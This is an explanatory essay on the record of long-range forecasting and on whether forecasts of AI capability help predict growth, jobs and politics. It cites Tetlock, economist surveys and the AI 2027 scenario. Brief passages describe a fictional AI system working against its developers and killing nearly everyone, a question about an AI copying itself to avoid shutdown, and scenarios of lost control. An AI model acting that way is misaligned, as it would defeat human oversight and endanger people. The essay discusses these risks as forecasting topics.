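Keynes and Kahn each made a few bold forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock was more systematic. From the late 1980s, he asked 284 experts for probabilities on thousands of political and economic questions, mostly looking one to five years ahead. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the experts struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields, and that they had trouble beating simple extrapolation on subjects such as changes of leader and economic growth.

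Journalists often exaggerated Tetlock's findings into a claim that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. But Tetlock did become very pessimistic about longer forecasts. In a 2015 passage quoted by Open Philanthropy, a funder that studied the subject for its own planning, he said there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious".

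Tetlock had already asked 13 of his participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years, the last of which came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored these forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Each time, participants estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and back this up with a test explosion. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would break away.

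The researchers counted people as experts on nuclear proliferation (the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries) if it had been a large part of their career. The first group had four of these experts and the second had eleven. The second group also had nine experts on borders. The researchers compared the experts with the other participants, with a simple rule that always predicted no change, and with another that gave every country the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

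| Average Brier score | Experts | Non-experts | Always "no change" | True frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

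Over 25 years, the proliferation experts' forecasts had half the error of a rule that used hindsight. Three countries on the list went nuclear, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. The experts had given each a chance of over 70 percent within 25 years, and the non-experts a little over 50 percent. The experts also raised fewer false alarms about countries such as Taiwan and Saudi Arabia. On borders, expertise made no detectable difference, and both groups' forecasts got worse faster than they did on proliferation. For borders that changed within 25 years, experts had given an average probability of 37 percent and non-experts 41 percent.

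Tetlock and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, adopt the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that expertise helps when causes are fairly regular but not so regular that everybody can see them. Every country that builds a nuclear weapon needs much the same materials and engineering, and its leaders must think the weapon is worth the sanctions. Borders, however, change for reasons that vary from place to place, so somebody who has studied secession in Quebec may know very little that helps with Sudan.

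In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, but sixty years later only nine did. Forecasters who looked only at which countries could afford a bomb and had dangerous neighbours would have expected far more than nine. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the experts did better because they also considered domestic politics, sanctions and the threat of attack. This is the clearest case in the record of people foreseeing how a technology would spread, although nuclear weapons were already more than forty years old when the experts made their forecasts.

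The study found a common error in how people extended forecasts to longer periods. If a country has a 10 percent chance of acquiring nuclear weapons in each five-year period, it has about a 41 percent chance over 25 years. Most people who started at 10 percent or higher raised their later forecasts by less than this calculation implies. The proliferation experts came closest to the correct arithmetic.

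Tetlock and colleagues also extrapolated the rise in forecasting error beyond their data. They projected that border forecasts would become no better than always saying "fifty-fifty" after a little more than 50 years, while proliferation experts would still beat that rule after 100. These projections are weak evidence because the curves were fitted to only three time horizons. "Fifty-fifty" is also an easy benchmark to beat for rare events. Over 25 years, always predicting no change in borders was more accurate than saying "fifty-fifty."

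The paper calls its study small and flawed, and says the questions were deliberately about slow-moving changes to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. Only three countries acquired nuclear weapons, so the experts' success in identifying such countries rests on very few events. Still, the study refutes the claim that nobody can say anything useful about politics 25 years ahead.

### Why the record is so thin

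A test of 47 people on two subjects should not carry this much weight, but little other evidence is as good. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from any of them.

Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be. Another from the same year was that "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" would exist by 2000, but it is unclear whether a program that could beat people at chess and do nothing else would count. The programmer Dan Luu scored the predictions of several well-known futurists and found most of Alvin Toffler's too vague to count. When Toffler was specific, he often called a trend important just before it stopped.

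Forecasts about measurable quantities are easier to check. Muehlhauser cites a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people by then. The true figures were about 370 and 6.15 billion, so both forecasts were about 3 percent too high. But most of each total already existed when the forecasts were made. The carbon dioxide forecast overestimated the increase between 1972 and 2000 by about a quarter. A forecast can look accurate because the quantity changes slowly, even if the forecaster misjudged the change.

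Few old forecasts came with probabilities, so their calibration is hard to judge. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each one a 50 percent chance, but very overconfident if they gave each one 90 percent. It is also hard to tell how difficult the predictions were. Luu gives Bryan Caplan, the critic of Hanson's growth forecast, a perfect record, but attributes it mostly to very conservative predictions and to taking the other side of other people's bad bets. Such a record is weak evidence about whether anyone can foresee a radical change.

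Most arguments about long-range forecasting therefore rely on hand-picked examples. Muehlhauser notes that optimists list old forecasts that look prescient, and pessimists list failures. The examples people remember were probably not typical. Keynes's essay has stayed famous partly because Keynes wrote it and partly because his range for living standards proved accurate. Nobody has collected the forecasts of all the other economists of 1930, so we can't tell how many gave equally confident ranges and missed.

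People who score past forecasts have often focused more on technology than on its social effects. The blog Cold Takes describes a scheme that sorted predictions into three groups: what technology could do, how it would interact with the economy, and how it would interact with culture. The scheme rated the cultural predictions least relevant and dropped any that had no bearing on technology. This made sense for its purpose, but the predictions about the economy and culture are the most useful for judging how well people foresee technology's social effects.

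### Does the record apply to a singularity?

All of these forecasters lived in, and made forecasts about, societies run by people. Tetlock and colleagues quote an expert who worried in 1997 about South Asia and North Korea because he thought sanctions could not overcome nationalist passions there. He was less sure about the Middle East, but thought that Israel and the United States were watching and would make building a bomb difficult. He was right about almost everything, but every step of his reasoning depends on how human governments behave. If superintelligences made the decisions, he would first have to find out what they wanted.

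A singularity would also remove the easy questions. About 65 percent of the probabilities in the study were zero, and most of those were correct because most countries stayed as they were. A forecaster who knew nothing about Sweden could score well by assuming that it would not build a bomb. During a singularity, "no change" might be the worst guess. Faster discovery would also make forecasts go out of date sooner.

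Good scores also depend on disasters not happening. In 1997 the proliferation experts put the probability of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5 percent on average, and the non-experts put it at 13 percent. There was no nuclear war, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if there had been one, the experts would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 to the non-experts' 0.73. Because history ran only once, we can't tell whether the experts understood the risk better or were lucky. Anyone who judged forecasters of AI catastrophe by what happened in the years before it would have the same problem.

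Earlier forecasters, however, worked under worse conditions than today's. Keynes gave no probabilities, and Kahn and Wiener only hinted at them. Tetlock's participants had about a minute per country. Forecasters now practise calibration, compete in tournaments and make numerical forecasts on very long-run questions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a tournament in which specialists and generalists made such long-run forecasts. Averaging several people's forecasts also helps. In the 25-year study, it improved accuracy most at the longest range, where much of the disagreement between forecasters seems to have been noise.

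There is some evidence that forecasting skill extends more than a few months ahead. In a later tournament that Tetlock helped to run, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance about a year before a question closed. The best performers, called superforecasters, did substantially better than chance that far ahead, and Open Philanthropy notes that they were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Nobody knows how much further their skill would extend. Someone who forecasts a few months ahead can learn from hundreds of results, but someone who makes 25-year forecasts might see only two rounds of results in a career.

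Better habits would have helped the old forecasters with only some of their errors. If Kahn and Wiener had given each innovation a 50 percent chance, their score would have improved from 0.45 to 0.25 without their knowing anything more about technology. To improve it further, they would have needed to know which inventions were coming. Keynes could have given a range for the working week, as he did for living standards. A range of 10 to 45 hours would have been correct, but his readers would have learned little from it except that people would probably not work much longer than they already did.

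## Does knowing how AI will progress help to forecast society?

Kahn and Wiener foresaw home computers and pocket telephones, but this did not help them predict the length of the working week. People who study AI might do better, because they follow one technology closely. If we had an accurate account of what AI systems will be able to do in each year until 2050, we would probably be less uncertain about growth, jobs and governments, and we can quantify how much less.

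### The value of a perfect AI forecast

Let $A$ be the path that AI capability takes and $Y$ the thing we want to forecast, such as economic growth. As in MacAskill's formula for the events of this century, the variance of $Y$ divides into a part that $A$ settles and a part that remains. The share that would disappear, on average, if we knew the path is

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid A])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

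If the path fixes the outcome exactly, $R$ is 1. If the average outcome is the same on every path, $R$ is 0.

Suppose AI is equally likely to take a slow path or a fast one. On the slow path, growth averages 2.5 percent a year with a standard deviation of 1 point. On the fast path, it averages 6 percent with a standard deviation of 8 points, because fast AI might bring a boom or a collapse. The two averages lie 1.75 points either side of the overall average, so the path settles a variance of $1.75^2$, or about 3.1. The variance that remains is the average of $1^2$ and $8^2$, which is 32.5. So

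$$R = \frac{3.1}{3.1 + 32.5} \approx 0.09$$

Knowing which path AI will take reduces the variance by only about 9 percent, even though average growth is more than twice as high on the fast path.

That average combines two very different cases. Before anyone knows which path AI will take, the standard deviation for growth is about 6 points. If AI turns out to be slow, it falls to 1, and forecasting growth becomes an ordinary job for economists. If AI turns out to be fast, it rises to 8, and we are less sure about growth than before.

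Variance also understates how much it helps to know how uncertain a forecast should be. Under the interval score, which penalizes both wide ranges and misses, the best 90 percent range for growth has an expected penalty of about 28 if we don't know the path of AI progress. If we do, the expected penalty averages about 19, assuming that growth on each path follows a bell curve. Most of the improvement comes from giving a narrow range when AI progress is slow.

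Forecasters do not know which path AI will take. A guess that was right 80 percent of the time would remove about 3 percent of the variance, compared with 9 percent if they knew the path.

### Asking economists to take the AI as given

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) made a similar calculation from real forecasts in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Most of the researchers work at American universities or at the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and surveys. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took about eight hours to complete.

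Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030. In the slow scenario, it can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does years of research in months or days. An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person. Respondents gave each scenario a probability, then forecast the American economy under each one and overall.

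On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. The table shows their median forecasts for 2050. The last column is $R$, calculated by comparing the rapid scenario with the slow and moderate ones as a single group.

| United States | Recent figure | 2050, overall | 2050, if AI is rapid | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
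| Yearly economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 3.7% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 1.9% |
| Median household income | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | under 0.1% |

Knowing whether AI progress would be rapid removed 5.1 percent of the variance in economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030. About 79 percent came from individual economists' uncertainty about growth within a given scenario, and another 16 percent from disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario. Disagreement about how fast AI would progress contributed only 0.3 percent. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI and growth mainly disagree about the AI.

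As in the invented case, fast progress made the economists less certain. The standard deviation of growth up to 2030 was about 1.5 points overall and 2 points in the rapid scenario. One respondent wrote that rapid progress could speed up innovation but might also bring costly retooling and systems that fail in complicated settings. Many others expected long delays before firms reorganised around AI, as happened with electricity.

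The economists thought rapid progress unlikely, but even if they had given it a 50 percent chance and kept their other forecasts, $R$ for growth up to 2030 would have been only about 8 percent. $R$ was also small among the AI specialists, at 6 percent for growth up to 2030 and 3.7 percent for growth around 2050, so the result doesn't depend on economists knowing little about AI.

But the survey's design probably makes the number too low. Respondents learned what AI could do in 2030 but nothing about the next twenty years, so the figures for 2050 do not measure the value of knowing the whole path. Two groups of scenarios are also a very coarse description of AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have pictured different abilities under the same label, and that some of their apparent disagreement about economics could be about AI. They also capped the extremes of the distributions,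 at 10 percent a year for growth, so that a few forecasts would not dominate the variance. The cap is reasonable for a normal economy, but it leaves out explosive growth, which is one of the outcomes people most want to know about.

Above all, $R$ in the survey describes what people believe. If the economists are wrong about the effects of machines that surpass people at most tasks, capability could matter far more than they think. No group's median forecast was near 30 percent growth, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too much on the historical charts shown next to the questions.

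*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes some of the more extreme views. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks economic growth could reach 30 percent a year or more by the end of the decade. Yudkowsky expects growth of about 5 percent a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". Both men expect machines far more capable than people but disagree about what happens next, so a perfect forecast of capability would not settle their dispute.

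Economists can also specify AI progress in a model instead of a survey. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) work out results for modest, substantial and extreme change. They then check how much those results depend on the supply of capital and on how easily wages adjust, neither of which a forecaster could learn by studying AI.

### Do people who understand AI foresee its effects?

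If knowing about AI greatly helped people forecast society, we might expect good AI forecasters to agree about AI's long-run consequences. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly tested this. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute took 169 superforecasters and specialists through four stages of forecasting and debate, rewarding accuracy and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The two groups ended far apart on AI, with the median AI specialist giving a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster giving 0.38 percent.

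By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and superforecasters had done about equally well overall, and much better than educated members of the public. Both groups had expected too much from climate technology and too little from AI. Language models scored much higher than they had predicted on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The superforecasters underestimated AI the most, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

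The group that was more surprised by AI also worried less about it. This is a reason to take the specialists' fears somewhat more seriously, but it is weak evidence that those fears are correct. A specialist who knows how companies train models might correctly predict a model's score on a mathematics test and still misjudge whether governments would react to a dangerous model in time.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from the two sides to try to find the source of the disagreement. The concerned participants gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12 percent. Together they looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One question they considered was whether independent evaluators would find an AI system that could copy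 itself and avoid shutdown.

The sceptics and the concerned participants did not move much towards each other. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5 percent of the gap between them, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty. They were much closer on whether AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30 percent and the concerned participants at 40. A large part of the dispute was therefore about how quickly society would change and how well it would adapt, and early AI results may not show either.

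Forecasters can also overestimate AI's technical progress over a single year while underestimating its economic effects. In a survey about 2025, respondents expected the best AI system to solve 88 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by the end of the year. The actual figure was 81 percent, but the leading AI companies earned about twice as much revenue as respondents expected. If the respondents assumed that better AI earns more, learning the correct test score would have led them to lower their revenue forecasts, which were already too low.

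People who agree about test scores can also disagree about the AI itself. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores. But it notes that two people can expect the same scores and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, because one thinks the tests are a weaker guide to real work. This is an important difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a company that wants to automate jobs.

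### AI 2027 and its first year

Unlike surveys, which ask about one quantity at a time, a scenario has to describe how technology and society develop together. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and three colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In the story, AI takes over OpenBrain's programming early in 2027 and helps produce superintelligence by the end of the year. China steals one of the company's models, and the American government becomes closely involved. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote that they were highly uncertain, but hoped the story would resemble reality enough to help people prepare.

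The story splits into two endings after researchers find signs that their most advanced system is working against them. A small committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending they carry on, and AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other they slow down and regain control, which leaves enormous power with a few people. The capabilities are the same up to the committee's decision, so a reader who predicted them all correctly still would not know which ending to expect.

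In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario is so detailed because working through a specific story produces hypotheses that people can examine, even if each is unlikely. He acknowledged that a vaguer story is more likely to be true. The scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises a 2021 blog post in which Kokotajlo predicted the next five years of AI, and lists a few of his mistakes. He thought AI would first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. The United States restricted chip exports to China about two years earlier than he predicted. He also expected a rise in AI-written propaganda, which mostly did not happen, although language models became able to write it. This third mistake most clearly shows that someone can foresee an ability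 and still overestimate its social effect.

Early in 2026 the team checked its predictions for 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that quantitative measures had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. That overall figure combines technology and business, which had rather different results:

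| Subject | Predicted for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Technology: SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Technology: length of programming task AI can do with 80% reliability | See below | 0.66 to 1.04 times the expected pace |
| Business: leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Business: leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Business: lead over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
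| Society: AI personal assistants | Struggle to become widely used | Struggled |

The programming score rose from 72 percent, but only by about a fifth as much as predicted. Revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, and one of the graders wrote in a later exchange on the blog Second Thoughts that it had moved further ahead since the grading. The task-length result is a range because the team first published an incorrect curve. Progress looks slow against that curve and on schedule against the one their model produced.

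This evidence is too limited to show whether the team is better at predicting technology or society. There were only 15 quantitative predictions, and seven of them concerned computing power. Several of the descriptive predictions were already true when the scenario appeared, and the team admitted that one of them was easy. The scenario's boldest social forecasts were for later dates. For example, it predicted turmoil in the job market for junior programmers and a protest of 10,000 people in Washington, both in late 2026.

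Some of the most important claims may be impossible to grade for now. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* pointed out that people can check a test score but can't confirm that a system has the goals its makers intended. In the commenter's view, this will remain a claim until researchers can measure it. The two endings of *AI 2027* depend on whether AI systems have the intended goals.

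Expectations about AI progress have changed repeatedly. The team's forecasts moved later during 2025, then earlier in 2026 after METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks that people who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier. He still puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 below 50 percent, and he warns that small changes in acceleration can shift the dates a lot.

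An earlier forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra shows how this happens. She predicted the growth in spending on computers quite well, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year. The later estimate was 200 percent. Over five years, algorithms would become about four times better at the first rate and 243 times better at the second.

### More code, but not more downloads

Programming is a good place to see how an AI ability affects the economy, because programmers adopted AI tools early and leave detailed records. In September 2026 the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent. They found that software releases rose by 30 percent, without a matching rise in downloads.

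Suppose a team used to make ten releases a year and write 1,000 lines of code for each. At the top of that range, it would now write 28,000 lines a year and make 13 releases, or more than 2,100 lines for each. A forecaster who knew about the extra code and expected releases to grow at the same rate would have predicted 180% more releases, when the increase was 30%. Her error would have been even larger if she had expected people's use of software to grow by 180% too.

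Deciding what to build, testing it and persuading people to try it can become bottlenecks, as construction did in the housing example. Users also have limited time, and a person with one good calendar app has little reason to download five more.

The extra code may have been useful even though downloads did not rise to match it. Companies may write software only for their own staff, existing programs can improve without gaining users, and some benefits may arrive later. But the results do show that a large increase at one stage, such as writing code, may not carry through to the next, such as people downloading it, even in the industry that knows most about AI. They also help explain how AI companies can sell more than forecasters expected without an equally large effect elsewhere, since customers pay to use the tools whether or not anyone wants what they make with them.

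### Are young workers losing jobs to AI?

The evidence on employment is harder to interpret because several studies reviewed by Karger and colleagues seem to conflict. In 2025 the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to others. In an August 2026 update, they put the gap at 19 percent but found no widespread displacement of workers.

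If AI tools caused the fall, firms that adopted them should have cut back on young workers more than firms that did not. Humlum and Vestergaard tested this with Danish data in a study they revised in March 2026. They found a similar decline among young workers, but no strong link to whether a worker's own firm had adopted generative AI. Something else may therefore have affected the same occupations at about the same time. For example, interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, and technology companies had hired heavily before that.

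Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, reported in February 2026 that employment in sectors highly exposed to AI had lagged behind the rest of the American economy since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen. This could happen if firms use AI for work they used to give to trainees and pay more for experienced staff who can check the results. It could also happen if beginners are the first people firms stop hiring when business is slow. A fourth study, by Gimbel and colleagues in 2025, found that the overall mix of occupations had hardly changed.

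These findings are partly compatible, because a fall in employment among the youngest workers in a few occupations can be large for them and barely visible in national figures. But the studies disagree about whether AI caused the fall, and the forecast depends on the cause. If AI caused it, better AI should deepen it, but if interest rates did, cheaper borrowing might reverse it whatever happens to AI.

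The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected unemployment among Americans aged 20 to 24 to be 9.5 percent in 2030, or 11 percent if AI progress was rapid. Both figures are within the historical range. The economists also ranked occupations by expected job growth, and their rankings were unrelated to a standard measure of how much of each job language models could speed up. They may have had good reasons, since demand for nurses, for example, depends on the age of the population as well as on software. Still, knowing which tasks AI can do evidently helped them very little in predicting which jobs would grow.

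### What a student of AI can add

A defender of AI forecasting could accept most of this but reply that people who study AI learn about more than its pace, including which abilities are likely to come first, what the systems cost to run, who controls them, and how they go wrong. These details could help a social forecaster more than knowing the overall pace.

Knowing when AI will advance is useful even to someone who cannot predict the effects. An AI researcher may not know how full automation will affect wages, but she can help estimate the year when past data will stop being useful for predicting them.

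The order in which AI gains abilities affects who gains and who loses. In the housing example, if robots come ten years after design software, builders have ten good years before their wages collapse, but none if both arrive together. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected blue-collar jobs to shrink from 13 percent of the workforce to 8 percent by 2050 if AI progressed rapidly, while white-collar jobs held steady at about 20 percent. But respondents who departed from the scenario usually imagined that AI's cognitive abilities would improve faster than robotics. If they are right, office workers could feel the effects first, and knowledge of robotics would help a forecaster judge how long it would take for manual workers to feel them too.

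High running costs can delay AI's effects on society for years after it gains an ability. Suppose a new system can do the work of a $40-an-hour employee but costs $1,000 an hour to run, so no ordinary firm would use it to replace the employee. If the running cost halves every year, the system will become cheaper than the employee in a little under five years. People who follow chips and algorithms can estimate how fast the cost will fall far better than a labour economist who only hears that machines can now do the job.

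Who controls the systems may matter even more for the distribution of wealth and power. *AI 2027* gave its leading company a comfortable lead, but the AI Futures Project later judged the real race to be much closer. A company far ahead of its rivals can charge more than it could if it had to compete with similar systems, and it can make decisions that nobody else can check. AI researchers have useful evidence about how large a lead is likely to be, such as how quickly rivals copy a new method. But a government could still change who has control by taking over a company or breaking it up, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of whether that will happen.

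How the systems misbehave could matter most. In the invented case, the fast path could have two equally likely versions. In one, people keep the systems under control and the economy grows by an average of 13 percent a year. In the other, they lose control and it shrinks by an average of 1 percent a year. If each version has a standard deviation of about 4 points, the fast path as a whole still has an average of 6 percent and a standard deviation of 8 points. But someone who knew both whether AI would be fast and which version was coming could remove more than three-quarters of the variance, compared with 9 percent from knowing only whether AI would be fast.

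The low numbers from Karger and colleagues show that people who learn only how capable AI will be in 2030 expect to remain very unsure about the economy. This does not mean that research on AI is of little use to social forecasters. Nobody has run a comparable survey in which respondents also learn whether the systems obey their owners, what they cost and how many companies have them. Such a survey would probably find a larger $R$, though part of the increase would come from facts about companies and governments rather than about AI.

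The practical benefit is also smaller than three-quarters, because nobody can yet predict which version of the fast path will happen. Researchers can test how a system behaves today, and a bad result is a useful warning. But a more capable system may behave differently, and whether anyone acts on the warning depends on competition, law and the people in charge.

AI could also help by making the forecasts itself. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the plans of economic studies and asked them to predict how large the effects would be. The test covered 3,068 results from 39 papers. The models did substantially better than a rule that always predicted no effect, and better than one that used the average effect from other papers. More capable models seemed to do better, though fewer of the results were recent enough to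 test the newest models fairly.

This is direct evidence that progress in AI can improve some forecasts about society. A government choosing between two training schemes could get a reasonable estimate of their effects before paying for either. But the Lucas critique applies to these forecasts too, since both the studies and the models' training data come from present-day economies.

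## How should people plan if outcomes cannot be forecast?

Governments and companies have to make decisions about AI now, even if no one can foresee the results. In March 2023, two well-known bloggers disagreed about whether not knowing the results is a reason to hold back.

### Cowen's plunge and Alexander's starship

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) that nobody is good at predicting even the medium-term results of a radical technology. He gave the example of printing, whose early users had no real idea what it would bring. By his account, it made possible the scientific and industrial revolutions, but also the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He responded to forecasts of an AI catastrophe with "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, including catastrophe.

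Cowen expected readers to ask whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land. He answered that nobody has the option of staying on the ground. He thought Americans' decades of physical safety and slow technological change would end whatever they did about AI. Since they would face radical uncertainty anyway, he argued, they might as well get the benefits of more intelligence, which could include help with other threats to humanity. He also feared that waiting would let China take the lead, and he saw no prospect of international cooperation. He concluded that "we should take the plunge", though he supported research on making AI safe and had funded some of it.

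Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI risk, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is concluding that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would know what it would do, but that would not be a reason to assume it was harmless.

Alexander tried three ways of making Cowen's argument work and rejected them all. The first is to argue that no major invention has ever killed humanity, so AI probably won't either. But someone else could count AI as a successor species and argue that more intelligent human species have always wiped out their predecessors. The second is to list a hundred things the aliens might do, note that killing everyone is only one of them, and put the danger at 1 percent. That number depends entirely on how finely the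 list divides the harmless possibilities. The third is to treat the chance of anything unproven as zero, as some doctors did before anyone had shown that the new coronavirus spread between people. Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33 percent.

He was right that ignorance alone can't make a danger small. But his own rule for ignorance, that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent, has a similar fault. The aliens might have come only to trade, only to study us, or only to kill us. At most one of these can be true, so they can't all have a probability of 50 percent.

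Alexander quoted Cowen at length but left out the passages on the plane, the end of stasis, and safety research. They contain Cowen's best argument, which holds even if AI isn't safe, as long as holding back would be no better. But to make that comparison, Cowen relied on forecasts of his own that a consistent radical agnostic couldn't make, such as that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad.

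Cowen replied, and Alexander answered him. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270* notes that part of the discussion was about whether Alexander had misunderstood the original post. In April 2023, Cowen asked on Marginal Revolution for a refereed paper with a formal model showing that the risk is high. He thought that if the chance of catastrophe was even 30 percent, somebody should be able to model how the pieces fit together. He granted that the lack of such a paper didn't prove the claims wrong. Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, agreed that researchers had written too few formal papers but doubted that a model would explain much. He aimed to show that the danger was a credible hypothesis. He thought most people who accepted that would want to investigate it, whether they put the risk at 10 percent or 90.

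Cowen also disliked the remedies. In an interview linked from *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he says that worried people are too ready to reduce freedom and empower the state because of a risk that is far from certain. He still makes broad forecasts himself. In *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?* (2025), Cowen and Balwit expect a crisis about what it is to be a person and a possible age of flourishing.

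Even if Cowen had accepted Alexander's 33 percent estimate of the risk, the two might still have disagreed about what to do, because a planner also needs to know what difference each action would make. A ten-year pause that cut the risk from 33 percent to 32.9 might not be worthwhile, while a cheap safety test that cut a risk of 2 percent to 1 percent would be well worth doing.

### Starting from the plan

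In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a report for the American policy research institute RAND, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) proposed a way to compare actions without first agreeing on a forecast. They thought long-range prediction had such a poor record that officials had mostly stopped asking what their choices would lead to beyond the next few years. They asked which actions today would be consistent with our long-term interests, instead of what the long-term future will bring.

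Their approach, now called robust decision making, is meant for deep uncertainty, where people can't agree on a model or on the probabilities of its outcomes. An ordinary planner forecasts the future and then picks the best plan for it. A robust planner works in the other direction:

1. Write down a plan, and say what would count as failure.
2. Run the plan through a very large number of futures on a computer, varying the assumptions each time.
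3. Find out what the futures in which it fails have in common.
4. Change the plan to cope with them, and pick signs that would show they were coming.
5. Watch for the signs, and revise the plan when they appear.

Suppose a government wants to pay everyone an income, at a cost of 10 percent of national income, and to fund it with a 20 percent tax on wages. If wages are 60 percent of national income, the tax raises 12 percent, which is enough. The government then simulates the plan in thousands of possible futures with different rates of growth and automation, and finds that it fails whenever wages fall below half of national income, however fast the economy is growing. The government can prepare for this without predicting whether it will happen, by passing a law that automatically starts a tax on profits if wages drop to 55 percent of national income.

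In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) describe a similar device for climate policy, which they call a safety valve. For example, a government could limit carbon emissions but sell extra permits to anyone who pays $50 a tonne. If cutting emissions turns out to cost $20 a tonne, companies make the cuts and the limit holds. If it costs $200, they buy permits instead and pay no more than $50 a tonne.

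Warning signs are less useful when change is fast. If wages' share of income falls by one point a year, the government has five years between the warning at 55 percent and the shortfall at 50, but only six months if it falls ten times faster. That is why the new tax has to start without another vote. Some futures also have no early warning signs. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, an economy heading for explosive growth looked for 75 years the same as one that wasn't.

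### A table of regrets

Planners also need a way to choose between plans that fail in different futures. One way is to look at regret, which is how much worse a plan does in some future than the best plan for that future would have done. If $u(a,s)$ is the payoff from plan $a$ in future $s$, the regret is

$$R(a,s) = \max_{a'} u(a',s) - u(a,s)$$

A cautious planner finds the largest regret that each plan could cause and chooses the plan for which it is smallest.

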